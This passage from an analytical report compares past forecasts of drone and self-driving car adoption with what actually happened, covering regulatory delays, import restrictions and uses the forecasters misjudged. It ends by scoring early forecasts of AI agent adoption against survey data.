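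### What waivers allowed

Waivers were meant to let advanced drone uses start before the rules generally allowed them. Few of the early waivers were for flights beyond visual line of sight. The FAA had granted more than 1,600 waivers by December 2017, and 86 percent were for flying at night. In 2024 it approved 809, of which 203 were for flights beyond visual line of sight, according to AUVSI's count in Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*. By December 2025 it had approved more than 1,000 waivers for such flights in total.

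Even with permission to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, most operators in the FAA's main trial programme kept someone watching. The programme recorded 48,383 such flights between 2020 and 2024, according to the FAA. Fewer than 763 of them, or 1.6 percent, had no visual observer, a second person who watches the aircraft or the sky around it. That figure comes from a 2025 audit described in Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. One operator told the auditors that the FAA had misrecorded its flights and that it had used no observers, so the true share may be higher. If the share is near 2 percent, the programme tested long-distance flight but saved little of the labour that makes delivery by van expensive.

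The best evidence that rules held back some uses is a CSIS example from September 2024, when Hurricane Helene cut off communities in North Carolina. Drones helped responders find blocked roads and landslides, but the line-of-sight rule hampered longer flights along flooded highways and deliveries to isolated places.

### AUVSI's forecast with the delay removed

AUVSI assumed that the airspace would open in 2015. Its benchmark of 100,000 farm drones in 2020 implies sales of about 28,800 in 2015, 57,600 in 2016 and 86,400 in 2017, for a total of about 172,800. By the end of 2017, owners had registered 110,604 small commercial drones for all uses.

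The length of the delay depends on when AUVSI expected the opening. It counted a full year of sales for 2015, which fits an opening that January, 20 months before Part 107. Moving the schedule back by 20 months leaves 16 months of sales by the end of 2017:

28,800 + (4/12 × 57,600) = 48,000

Measured from Congress's deadline of September 2015 instead, the delay was 11 months. That leaves 25 months of sales:

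28,800 + 57,600 + (1/12 × 86,400) = 93,600

Allowing for either delay turns an overestimate into an underestimate, but only if every registered drone counts as a farm drone. The FAA estimated from market studies that 17 percent of commercial drones, or about 18,800, were in agriculture. It also estimated that ordinary commercial drones cost about $2,500 on average and professional models $25,000, and that the fleet included some 3,000 professional models. At those prices, all the registered drones together would have cost about $344 million. AUVSI had forecast spending of $6.9 billion across all uses over the three years.

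| Schedule | Farm drones sold by end of 2017 | Ratio to all registered drones | Ratio to farm drones | Ratio for spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 172,800 | 1.6 | 9.2 | 20 |
| 11 months later | 93,600 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 11 |
| 20 months later | 48,000 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 5.6 |

On a logarithmic scale, the delay accounts for between 28 and 58 percent of the error in AUVSI's farm drone forecast. The rest comes from AUVSI misjudging how many farmers would buy them. The spending forecast remains at least five times too high because AUVSI expected drones to cost more than ten times as much as they did.

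AUVSI could reply that Part 107 did not open the airspace in the way it had assumed. A 160-acre field is half a mile across, and a pilot at one edge can barely see a small drone at the other, so the line-of-sight rule made drones less useful on large farms. The rule may explain part of the remaining gap in farm drones, but not the price.

The delay also matters less for later years, because AUVSI expected sales to grow by only 5 percent a year after 2017. Moving the schedule 20 months later lowers the 2025 sales forecast by about 8 percent. The 2025 spending forecast was about four times too high, and it is still close to four times too high after this adjustment.

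### Countries with looser drone rules

AUVSI's schedule adds up to just over a million farm drones sold by 2025, and it expected each to last 11 years, so nearly all would still have been in use. Japan, which AUVSI took as its model, allowed crop-spraying helicopters and had twenty years of experience with them. Scaled up to American farmland, its fleet would be about 87,500 aircraft, or about a twelfth of AUVSI's total.

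China came closer to AUVSI's figure. Cheap spraying drones spread there from about 2016, with light regulation and, in some provinces, purchase subsidies. Official counts passed 100,000 around 2020 and reached about 250,000 in 2024. China has somewhat less arable land than the United States, so the same density on American farmland would mean about 300,000 drones, which is less than a third of AUVSI's figure but far more than American farmers have. Most spraying drones in the United States weigh more than 55 pounds, so Part 107 doesn't cover them, and the American register of all drones that heavy held 8,637 aircraft at the end of 2025.

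Regulation probably explains some of the gap between China and the United States, since an American operator needs an exemption before spraying commercially with a large drone. Subsidies and farm size also differ. A Chinese farmer with a small plot may be replacing a backpack sprayer, while an American farmer already owns a tractor with a wide spray boom.

Rwanda offers a cleaner comparison, because Zipline flew the same type of aircraft there and in the United States under different rules. The company signed an agreement with the Rwandan government in February 2016 and by October was delivering blood to hospitals, far beyond any pilot's sight. It made its first regular medical deliveries in the United States in 2020, in North Carolina, under an emergency waiver during the pandemic. American rules plausibly delayed this use by about three and a half years, although American hospitals also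 needed it less because they had better roads and established couriers. The comparison doesn't apply to home parcel delivery, because Zipline's parachute drops needed an open landing area and its newer tethered model began regular service only in 2025.

Australia has had national drone rules since 2002, earlier than almost any other country. Wing began testing there in 2014, but it missed its 2017 launch date in Australia too, and opened there only six months before its first American service. If American rules had been the main reason for the missed date, Wing should have opened in Australia years earlier than in the United States. Australia did let Wing expand more, and Wing made most of its deliveries there over the next few years, but it closed its Canberra service in 2023.

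Amazon also moved much of its testing abroad, to Britain, where it made its trial delivery in 2016. It had complained in 2015 that the FAA took so long to approve a test aircraft that the model was already obsolete. American rules clearly hampered the testing, but British permission to test did not bring an early service. About a decade passed before Amazon had a regular delivery site in England.

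### Legal openings for driverless cars

Nevada passed the first American law on self-driving cars in 2011, and California followed in 2012. Other states competed for test fleets with looser rules. Arizona's governor invited testing by executive order in 2015, and in March 2018 explicitly allowed cars with nobody aboard. Texas passed a law in 2017 that allowed driverless cars without a special permit and stopped its cities from adding rules. California required separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. Companies also needed permission from another agency to charge passengers.

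The table compares the date when each place allowed cars with nobody at the wheel with the start of a driverless service for customers.

| Place | Legal opening | First driverless service | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | September 2017 | Cruise in Austin, December 2022 | 5.3 years |
| Arizona | March 2018 | Waymo near Phoenix, October 2020 | 2.6 years |
| California | April 2018 | Cruise in San Francisco, June 2022 | 4.2 years |
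| Germany | July 2021 | None yet | 5.4 years so far |
| Wuhan and Chongqing | August 2022 | Baidu, August 2022 | None |
| Britain | Pilot services planned from spring 2026 | None yet | Under a year |
| New York | None | None | Not applicable |

Rules do not seem to have been the main obstacle to driverless services. Companies promised these services for 2017 to 2020, but Arizona, where the rules were permissive, got only one, in a few suburbs at the end of that period. Texas got none, although its law was as open as any in the country, and for five years no company had a driverless service to offer there.

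Companies operated in California despite its stricter system. Cruise carried paying passengers without a driver in San Francisco six months before it opened in Austin, and about half of Waymo's fleet now operates in San Francisco and Los Angeles. The companies had their engineers and many likely customers there. But permits slowed expansion within the state. Waymo did not receive permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023, nearly three years after it opened to the public near Phoenix.

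Companies' own failures also halted testing and service in states with permissive rules. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking away from the road. The governor suspended Uber's testing within days. After California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023, Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every state, including Texas and Arizona, where the law still allowed them.

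Federal rules had a narrower effect. American safety standards were written for cars with steering wheels, and a manufacturer could get exemptions for only 2,500 vehicles a year. The House of Representatives voted in 2017 to raise the limit to 100,000, but the Senate never passed the bill. General Motors applied in 2018 to run cars without a steering wheel and never received permission. The rules held back purpose-built vehicles, but they don't explain why companies using ordinary cars were also late.

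Germany's law on self-driving vehicles is well ahead of the technology. In 2021 Germany became the first country to allow Level 4 vehicles in regular service nationwide, within approved areas, and it added detailed approval rules in 2022. More than five years after the law took effect, the country still has no driverless taxi service for the public.

The history of Level 3 cars in Germany gives more support to the industry's complaint. Parliament allowed drivers to hand over control to the car in 2017, but carmakers had no international technical standard for approving such a system until January 2021. Audi announced a Level 3 system in 2017 and gave up on it in 2020, partly because it had no way to get approval. Mercedes received approval in December 2021 and made its first sale five years after the German law. For more than three of those years, no carmaker could have won approval under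 the standard.

Regulation has become a bigger constraint since Waymo and Baidu made driverless service work. Baidu's cars were ready in Wuhan and Chongqing, so it opened to paying passengers there as soon as it had permits. New York is the clearest case of law as the obstacle. A 2017 state law allowed tests only with a driver and under police supervision. General Motors announced tests in Manhattan under that law, but they never took place. By 2025 Waymo had a working service elsewhere and wanted to operate in New York, but it could test there only with a person at the wheel. In early 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow limited driverless services outside New York City.

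Until about 2021, no company could have met the British government's target of cars without a human operator, whatever the law allowed. Since then, Britain has mainly lacked a legal route to commercial service, which the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is not due to complete until the second half of 2027. Waymo's years of driverless service in Arizona suggest that Britain could have had a working service sooner under an earlier law, although London's streets would have taken extra work.

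### Two ways to treat a rule that does not exist yet

Many forecasters assumed that a rule would arrive on the announced date. AUVSI did so in 2013, as did RethinkX when it started its ten-year forecast for self-driving cars from an approval in 2021. Forecasters had reason to be more careful. By 2014 government auditors were publicly predicting that the FAA would miss its deadline, and the later deadlines in the table above were also missed.

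The FAA leaves proposed rules out of its forecasts until they are final. It has a good reason, because forecasting the effects of its own unfinished rule would make it seem to have already decided the matter. But this makes the forecasts most likely to be wrong when a major rule takes effect, which is when readers need them most.

An invented example shows how much each habit can distort a forecast. Suppose a new use needs a rule, starts at 1,000 flights a day when the rule arrives and doubles every year after that. The forecast is for five years after the rule's planned date. The rule has a 25 percent chance of arriving on time, which would lead to 32,000 flights a day, a 35 percent chance of coming a year late (16,000), a 25 percent chance of coming two years late (8,000) and a 15 percent chance of not arriving in the period (none). The average weighted by probability is 15,600 flights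 a day. Assuming the rule arrives on time gives about twice that, and ignoring the rule gives zero.

The FAA's 2018 forecast came closest to showing adoption under both existing and looser rules. Its base case kept the existing limits, while its high case, according to JD Supra, assumed more flights beyond visual line of sight, over people and at night.

| End of year | Base case, limits unchanged | High case, limits eased | Actual cumulative registrations |
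|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 158,900 | 168,339 | 277,386 |
| 2019 | 229,400 | 268,937 | 385,450 |
| 2020 | 312,100 | 410,862 | 488,043 |
| 2021 | 407,400 | 604,550 | 622,055 |
| 2022 | 451,800 | 717,895 | 726,936 |

Registrations exceeded the high case every year, including the three years before the FAA eased any of the limits. The rules on distance and darkness evidently had little effect on how many drones people bought, because most owners wanted a camera they could fly nearby. They did affect what the drones could do, which registration counts do not measure.

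Forecasts could also be wrong when they assumed the right rules. In March 2016 the FAA assumed that commercial drones would fly only by day and within sight for the next five years (State Aviation Journal's *FAA Releases 2016 to 2036 Aerospace Forecast*). Apart from waivers, that proved almost exactly right, but the sales forecast based on it was nearly 30 times too high.

Pending rules can also change behaviour before they take effect. The FAA used to forecast the number of large drones from new exemptions. In its 2026 forecast, it reported that exemptions were falling while registrations rose, and suggested that operators were waiting for permanent rules instead of applying under the old ones. It thought some might be delaying purchases for the same reason. A forecast that leaves out a proposed rule can therefore miss effects that begin before the rule is final.

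### Restrictions on foreign drones

Almost all these forecasters assumed regulation would open the market, whether early or late. AUVSI's nine conditions did not include continued access to foreign aircraft. China now makes roughly 90 percent of the world's commercial drones, and American drone imports have since collapsed.

| Drones imported | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.55 pounds | 655,700 | 310,000 | 9,500 |
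| Small | 373,800 | 155,000 | 42,700 |
| Over 55 pounds | 3,100 | 5,144 | 3,787 |

The total fell by 88 percent in 2025 alone. The FAA reports a fall of nearly 75 percent, which does not match its own figures for the three classes.

Restrictions explain part of this. From late 2024, American customs officers held some shipments from DJI, the largest Chinese drone maker, under a law against forced labour. In 2025 the government raised tariffs on Chinese goods steeply, and DJI kept some new models off the American market. The best-known restriction came too late to affect these figures. In late December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve any device that transmits radio signals, stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones, though models it had already approved remained legal.

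But about three quarters of the fall in small-drone imports in 2025 came from Malaysia, whose share dropped from 56 percent in 2024 to less than 1 percent in 2025. Tariffs on China can't explain that unless the Malaysian shipments were Chinese drones sent through Malaysia, and the trade figures don't show whether they were. The import volume of the lightest drones had already halved in 2024, which fits the FAA's view that many people who took up the hobby during the pandemic had dropped it.

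The FAA also attributes weak demand to higher prices, and reports that the average price of an imported small drone rose from about $3,000 to $4,500. But its table by country lists $96.9 million of imports for 42,735 small drones, or about $2,270 each, so the $4,500 average probably reflects the same double counting as the FAA's larger import total.

The fall in imports has hardly affected commercial drone registrations so far. Owners registered about 126,000 commercial drones in 2025, more than twice the number of small and lighter drones imported that year. Dealers must have been selling from stock, owners registering drones they had bought earlier, or American factories supplying more than before. Only the increase in American supply could continue for long. The FAA calls imports a leading indicator, and if it is right, new registrations should fall much further than they did in 2025.

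The proposed rule for flights beyond visual line of sight may limit the supply of drones. It would require an agreement between the United States and the country where a drone is made, which critics call a backdoor ban on Chinese drones, according to CSIS. If the FAA keeps that condition, companies could fly farther but would have fewer drones to choose from, and a forecast that accounted for the longer flights but not the smaller supply would be too high.

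## Uses that forecasts missed or misjudged

AUVSI's farm drone forecast was at least 2.6 times too high, even with its schedule moved to match the actual rules. The rest of the error comes from misjudging what people wanted the machines for. Forecasters left out some uses, got the size of others wrong, and expected some that have not arrived.

### Farms, houses and police forces

AUVSI concluded in 2013 that farming and public safety made up about 90 percent of the potential drone market, with farming at least ten times the size of public safety. Its experts could not agree on how many drones estate agents would buy, so it put property photography under "other" with pipeline inspection and all remaining uses. It called 10 percent a lower bound for this group's share, but used only about 4 percent in its spending calculation.

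AUVSI's records soon contradicted the earlier forecast. In April 2016 it analysed more than 3,000 of the exemptions that companies needed before Part 107, and found that aerial photography was the most common use, followed by real estate and inspection (General Aviation News (2016)). The FAA's forecast was closer. The agency expected five main markets: industrial inspection, real estate and aerial photography, agriculture, insurance, and government (Van Wagenen (2016), *Everything You Need to Know about the FAA's Latest 20-Year Market Outlook*). A year later, ENR reported that the FAA put photography first, at 34 percent of commercial drones, followed by inspection and real estate at 26 percent each and farming at 21 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because many drones had several uses.

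The FAA now surveys drone owners every year. For its *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Survey Report 2024*, it emailed 97,857 people, aiming for 30 from the hobby register and 30 from the commercial register in each county. Twenty-two percent of the commercial registrants replied. Respondents who flew for work rated how active they were in each of 15 sectors. Real estate and construction came first, farming fourth, and police and emergency work sixth. Setting the same quota for every county gives rural counties more weight than their share of drones, so the raw counts probably overstate farming.

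| Evidence | Leading uses | Place of farming |
|---|---|---|
| AUVSI forecast, 2013 | Farming, then public safety | 92% of spending |
| FAA list of main markets, 2016 | Industrial inspection named first | Third of five |
| Exemptions, 2016 | Aerial photography, real estate, inspection | Below the top three |
| FAA estimate of uses, 2017 | Aerial photography (34%) | 21% |
| FAA survey, 2024 | Real estate, construction | Fourth of 15 |

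The ranking of drone uses depends partly on what a survey asks. In 2018 the FAA asked how many missions each drone flew for each purpose, and research and training ranked first with 21 percent. Drone Analyst objected that businesses new to drones naturally flew many practice missions, and that only 8 percent of owners had replied. Photography is also a technique that many trades use. In a worldwide survey summarised in heliguy's *Global State of Drones 2025*, its share fell from 28 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in 2025, partly because operators now treat it as part of a mapping or inspection job. AUVSI could similarly argue that photographing a field is part of farming, but farming had only 21 percent even in the FAA's 2017 estimate, which let one drone count under several uses.

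AUVSI did better on public safety. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Public Safety Drones Update* (2018) searched local news and official records and found at least 910 agencies with drones, 599 of them police or sheriff's departments. Later counts of police forces with drones vary. Axios' *AI drones are America's newest cops* (2025) gives about 1,500 for late 2024, and CJTTEC, a centre that evaluates police technology, estimates 1,700. DroneXL (2025) reports a police drone association's figure of about 6,000 programmes, "up from just a handful five years ago". The 2018 count contradicts the claim of "just a handful", so the 6,000 figure should also be treated with some caution.

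Purchases by emergency organisations can still be roughly estimated. Those in the FAA's 2024 survey owned 4.4 drones on average, and each drone lasted 3.1 years, so an organisation buys about 1.4 a year. If fire and rescue services still make up a third of the agencies, a count of 1,700 to 6,000 police forces means that the agencies together buy about 3,600 to 13,000 drones a year. AUVSI's forecast allowed for at most 13,000 in 2025, so it was between roughly right and 3.5 times too high, a much smaller error than for farming.

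However, AUVSI misjudged what kind of drone these organisations would use. It expected a police drone to cost about as much as a fully equipped patrol car, but 82 percent of the drones the organisations reported weighed 5 pounds or less.

Police also fly drones for more mundane purposes than AUVSI described. Many forces want to launch drones from rooftops to reach emergency calls before officers do. The FAA issued more than 950 waivers in the eight months after it simplified its approvals in April 2025, according to its *Drone Debrief*. The digital rights group EFF counted over 1,000 agencies with the new waivers by February 2026, compared with 976 waivers in the previous seven years. When CJTTEC counted programmes for such flights, it found only several dozen. An analysis cited by EFF found that police in Chula Vista, California, often sent drones to low-risk calls, such as loud music complaints.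 Police elsewhere use drones to issue traffic tickets and enforce beach curfews, DroneXL reports.

### Crop spraying

AUVSI's forecast for farm drones covered both photographing and spraying crops. Its growth rate implies sales of about 128,000 farm drones of all kinds in 2025. According to the FAA, owners registered 1,432 new large spraying drones in the United States in 2024 and 592 in 2025.

Reduced supply may explain part of the fall, because imports of large drones from China dropped from 3,765 to 894 in the same year. But registrations of other large drones rose from 1,368 to 4,161. The FAA does not say what owners use these drones for, and has expanded its annual survey to find out. They may turn out to have another use that no forecast included.

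The boom in spraying drones in China shows that AUVSI was right to expect farmers to want them. But it estimated American sales by scaling Japan's sales by farmland alone, without accounting for how much larger American farms are.

### Commercial drones that people fly for fun

None of the early market forecasts counted hobby flying as a use of commercial drones, but a large share of the people on the commercial register fly only as a hobby.

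| Survey year | Flew for work at least once | Flew only for fun |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 52.5% | 36.1% |
| 2024 | 56% | 36% |
| 2025 | 65.5% | 26.7% |

The drop in 2025 may not be real. That year the FAA invited 321,696 owners to take its survey, more than three times as many as before, and for the first time sampled owners with more than two registered aircraft, who fly more for work, as a separate group. The low response rate adds doubt, since people who have lost interest in their drone are probably less likely to respond. Only 7.8 percent of the commercial respondents in 2025 said they had not flown at all.

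The FAA's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Survey Report 2023* suggests that some owners are confused about which register they belong on. It also considers whether hobbyists register as commercial operators to get waivers they couldn't otherwise receive, but just 5 percent of those who flew only for fun had applied for one.

The FAA estimated total flights in 2024 by multiplying the survey answers by the number of active operators in each state. It got 16.7 million work flights and 21.7 million flights by people on the hobby register. Americans flew small drones more often for fun than for work, even without counting the leisure flights of commercial registrants. The work flights come to about 45,500 a day. Linkel's study for NASA had forecast about 1.9 million a day by 2022, more than 40 times as many.

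### The camera drone

The FAA's earliest forecasts were too low by a factor of 11 for 2017 and 20 for 2020. The best evidence of what officials had in mind at the time is a 2013 report from the Volpe Center, another part of the Department of Transportation. *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Service Demand 2015-2035* includes business cases for cargo, police work, power line and pipeline inspection, farming, assistance to pilots, and relaying communications from the stratosphere, but none for photographing houses or weddings.

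The Volpe study described drones far more capable than the ones most people bought. Flight Safety Foundation, citing the study, describes a small drone as flying at up to 10,000 feet and 50 to 75 miles per hour for one to four hours. The average work flight in the FAA's 2025 survey lasted 24 minutes at about 225 feet. The Volpe study also included a lighter class, from 1 to 4.5 pounds, as a possible surveillance tool. That class is close to what most people bought, but the forecast was still low. The National Academies' *Airports and Unmanned Aircraft Systems* reprints the yearly figures, which put commercial drones at 5,125 in 2021 and 20,000 in 2026. The active register held about 328,000 at the end of 2021, or 64 times the forecast.

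In January 2013 the Chinese company DJI began selling the Phantom, a ready-to-fly quadcopter that cost less than $700 and could carry a small camera. Its successors improved quickly because hobbyists bought them in large numbers, and businesses found that the same machines were good enough for work. By 2017 the FAA reported that more than 95 percent of the commercial fleet was off-the-shelf consumer aircraft. In 2019 it expected that share to fall only to about 85 percent by 2023.

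Radio data suggest that most drones in use in the US are small and fly close to their pilots. Most drones must now broadcast their identity and position, and researchers funded by the FAA collected these signals in 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* reports that 93.7 percent of the drones among the 22 most common models weighed 3 pounds or less. Nearly half of the readings came from hovering drones, and more than 92 percent of operations took place within half a nautical mile of the pilot. The data include both work and leisure flights, but ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic* reports that most flights took place in daylight on weekdays, which suggests that many were for work.

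Falling prices can account for most of the FAA's early error. AUVSI assumed a price of about $36,500 per drone. If the FAA had a similar aircraft in mind, its forecast of 10,000 drones for 2017 implied a fleet worth $365 million. The 110,604 drones registered by then cost about $344 million at the FAA's later price estimates. On that assumption, the FAA's forecast was close on total spending but too low by a factor of 11 on the number of drones. The match is partly luck, since the $36,500 price comes from a different forecast, but the large underestimate is hard to explain without a fall in price.

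Armed groups and armies also used the same cheap drones in war. The Islamic State group dropped grenades from consumer drones in the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies used DJI camera drones to find targets, and workshops built attack drones from racing-drone parts. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million of these attack drones in 2025.

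Military planners had long expected to use more drones, but of a different kind. The Volpe Center forecast that the American armed forces would have about 14,000 drones in 2035, plus 5,000 aircraft able to fly with or without a pilot. These figures are only loosely comparable with Ukraine's, because most attack drones fly once and Ukraine is fighting a war. Still, none of the commercial forecasts covered the possibility that a hobby product could become a main weapon. The military use also affected the civilian market by strengthening the security case for restricting Chinese drones.

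### Cars: fleets and driver assistance came first

Most of the forecasting models assumed that people would buy self-driving vehicles much as they buy ordinary cars, but the first ones in regular use were taxis owned by their operators.

According to S&P Global Mobility, the sensors and computers for self-driving are too expensive for most private buyers, and carmakers do not expect customers to pay an extra five-figure sum for them. A taxi company can spread the cost over 20 or more hours of work a day. If the equipment costs $30,000 and lasts five years, a private car driven for an hour a day runs for 1,825 hours, so the equipment costs about $16 per hour of driving. For a taxi that works only ten hours a day, it costs about $1.64 an hour, and the company also saves the driver's wage.

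Forecasters could have worked out in 2013 that self-driving cars would operate in fleets. In 2016 or 2017, Lyft, BCG and RethinkX all predicted shared self-driving cars. They were right about the kind of service but greatly overestimated its size.

Private buyers got supervised driver assistance (Level 2) instead of self-driving cars. In China, 64 percent of new passenger cars had it in 2025. At that share, Chinese buyers purchase about 13 million Level 2 cars a year, or roughly 2,600 for every self-driving vehicle sold worldwide. In the United States, Tesla had about 1.1 million active users of its supervised system at the end of 2025, and General Motors had more than 500,000 cars on the road with its hands-free motorway system.

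Driver assistance turned out to be profitable in itself, not just a step toward self-driving cars. Carmakers had a reason to stop at Level 2, because at Level 3 much of the responsibility for crashes moves to them. S&P Global Mobility therefore expects Level 2 to become standard equipment on many cars, and says nearly every carmaker is focusing on its more capable versions. This partly explains why Chinese officials' targets for Level 2 were too low while their target for Level 3 went unmet.

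Driverless vehicles came into use much earlier in mines and ports. A container terminal in Rotterdam has used driverless carriers since 1993, and Komatsu, a Japanese maker of mining equipment, put driverless trucks into commercial service at a Chilean copper mine in 2008. The research firm GlobalData counted about 2,000 driverless trucks in surface mines worldwide in mid-2024, when Waymo had several hundred cars. There is no comparable count for ports, but one terminal in Tianjin, China, opened in 2021 with 76 driverless trucks.

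By definition, forecasts of road vehicles excluded the self-driving machines that had worked for years on sites where a company controls the roads and keeps the public out. Those machines were still useful evidence, because a forecaster who used them as a model would have expected self-driving vehicles to spread one limited area at a time, as robotaxis have done.

### Sorting the misjudged uses

| Use | Forecast | Outcome | Mistake |
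|---|---|---|---|
| Flying commercial drones for fun | None | 27 to 36% of commercial operators | Left out |
| Consumer drones in war | None in the commercial forecasts | Millions a year | Left out |
| Property photography | Minor | Among the leading uses | Too small |
| Farm drones in the United States | Most of the market | About a fifth of drones | Too large |
| Level 2 cars in China | 25% of new cars by 2025, with Level 3 | 64% | Too small |
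| Private self-driving cars | 230,000 to 1 million sales in 2025, including fleets | No private sales | Not yet arrived |
| Communications relays in the stratosphere | A business case | Trials | Not yet arrived |

Parcel delivery by drone belongs somewhere between the last two mistakes, because it arrived years late and remains far smaller than forecast.

### When unforeseen uses make up the difference

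These mistakes could bias forecasts in predictable ways. Forecasters tend to name the uses that look largest in advance, and a use can look largest because someone has overestimated it. Forecasts for named uses are therefore likely to be too high. Uses that nobody lists count as zero, which lowers the total and can partly offset the overestimates.

AUVSI's forecast overestimated farm drones and underestimated other uses. It implied sales of about 122,000 drones for all uses in 2020, about 1.3 times the roughly 94,000 registered. For farm drones alone, the forecast was about 5 times the actual number if farming's share was still 21 percent. Photographers, builders and hobbyists made up for most of the shortfall in farm drones. The FAA's 2012 forecast had no inflated estimate of a single use to offset the uses it missed, and it came out far too low.

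The pattern does not hold everywhere. In Linkel's study, the 14 nearby uses other than farming came to about 105,000 missions a day, more than twice the FAA's estimate of all work flights in 2024. Forecasts of self-driving cars were too high, both for private cars and in total, and no unforeseen use made up the difference. Driver assistance was very successful, but cars that have it still need a driver, so they don't count towards the self-driving forecasts.

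The difference probably arose because people could experiment more easily with drones than with self-driving vehicles. Anyone could buy a camera drone for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars and try it on a roof, a crime scene or a battlefield. Robotaxis were not on sale, and a driverless mining truck costs millions of dollars and needs a specially prepared site. Unforeseen uses probably add most to total adoption when a machine is cheap, on open sale and adaptable, but a handful of cases can't show how large the effect usually is.

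Since 2019, the FAA has forecast total drone registrations from their past trend, which avoids having to list the uses. Its forecasts of the next year's cumulative registrations have missed by about 4 percent on average, even though a quarter or more of the operators fly only for fun. Such forecasts are much less helpful to someone who needs to know about one use. A company that insures spraying drones could not have learned from the FAA's total that new registrations of those drones would fall by 59 percent in 2025.

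## What the record suggests for forecasts of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Analysts, AI companies and governments have forecast how widely companies and consumers will use agents by particular dates, and the first of those dates have now arrived. The forecasters had very little data to extrapolate from, much like drone forecasters before the FAA opened its drone register.

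### Forecasts with dates

The technology advisory firm Gartner has published many of the most quoted forecasts of AI agent adoption. In August 2025, it forecast that 40 percent of business applications would include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 percent (Gartner, 2025). It later forecast that at least 80 percent of governments would use agents to automate routine decisions by 2028 (Gartner, 2026). *Gartner sees untamed growth in agentic AI* (2026) reports a forecast of 150,000 agents per Fortune 500 company by 2028, up from about 15 in 2025. *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026) lists two more forecasts, one by Gartner and one by the consultancy Deloitte.

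| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, September 2024 | One billion agents on its platform (a target) | End of 2025 |
| Deloitte, November 2024 | 25% of companies that use generative AI start trials of agents | 2025 |
| OpenAI, January 2025 | First agents join the workforce and change companies' output | 2025 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 |
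| Gartner, June 2025 | Companies cancel more than 40% of agent projects | End of 2027 |
| Gartner, August 2025 | 40% of business applications include agents | End of 2026 |
| China's State Council, August 2025 | More than 70% use of agents and smart devices (a target) | 2027 |
| Deloitte, November 2025 | A market of $35 billion to $45 billion, from $8.5 billion in 2026 | 2030 |
| Gartner, March 2026 | 80% of governments automate routine decisions with agents | 2028 |
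| Gartner, April 2026 | 150,000 agents per Fortune 500 company | 2028 |

The four forecasts due in 2025 had mixed results. Deloitte's was too low. In McKinsey's survey that year, 62 percent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. That gives an error ratio of about 0.4, although experimenting is a looser test than a formal trial. Salesforce almost certainly missed its target of a billion agents by a wide margin. According to VoxBooster, a vendor's blog, Salesforce had signed 29,000 deals for its agent product by early 2026, so it would have needed an average of about 34,000 agents per deal to reach the target.

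Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that in 2025 the first agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". Coding agents did arrive that year, but most companies saw little change in output. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. By his account this was true of many Anthropic teams by October 2025, but the share across the industry was far lower.

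Gartner's forecast for business applications is due in less than four weeks, but nobody will be able to score it, because no one keeps a list of business applications or records which of them include an agent. The same announcement also gives the figure as "up to 40%", which any outcome from 0 to 40 percent would satisfy. Two months before that announcement, Gartner had forecast that 33 percent of applications would include "agentic AI" by 2028. The later forecast raised the number and moved the date two years earlier, though the change of term may explain part of the revision.

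China's target has a similar problem. It combines agents with new kinds of smart devices, so phones could meet most of it, just as Level 2 cars alone could meet China's target for Levels 2 and 3. Spending forecasts are no clearer. The research firm IDC, as cited by VoxBooster, expects IT spending on agentic AI to reach $1.3 trillion by 2029, about 30 times Deloitte's figure for 2030. The two firms must be counting very different things.

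### Businesses' forecasts of their own AI use

Forecasts from an official survey are much easier to score. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it within six months. The questions cover all AI, so they provide little information about agents in particular, but the survey has three years of expectations to compare with outcomes.

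*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024), a Census working paper, reported that 5.4 percent of firms used AI in February 2024 and that firms' answers implied a rate of about 6.6 percent by early autumn. Growth figures in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, imply that the actual rate that September was about 5.7 percent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) put the rate at 18 percent and reported an expected rise to about 22 percent.

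| Expectation | Expected share | Actual share | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024, for autumn 2024 | 6.6% | 5.7% | 1.15 |
| Early 2025, for mid-2025 | About 9% | About 9% | About 1 |
| Winter 2025–26, for mid-2026 | 22% | 21.1% | 1.04 |
| The same, if read as for autumn 2026 | 22% | 24.2% | 0.91 |

The last two rows show the same forecast under two sets of dates. The abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* dates the 18 percent to between November 2025 and January 2026 and the 22 percent to six months later. A summary by the same researchers dates them to April and autumn 2026. The Census results collected in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* average 21.1 percent from mid-May to late July and 24.2 percent from mid-September to early October. The 22 percent forecast was therefore slightly too high by the abstract's dates and about 10 percent too low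 by the summary's.

Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, describe a learning curve in which businesses first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then faster, and recently at about the expected rate. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports an average error of at most 2 percentage points. An error of 2 points is large, though, when 5 percent of firms use AI.

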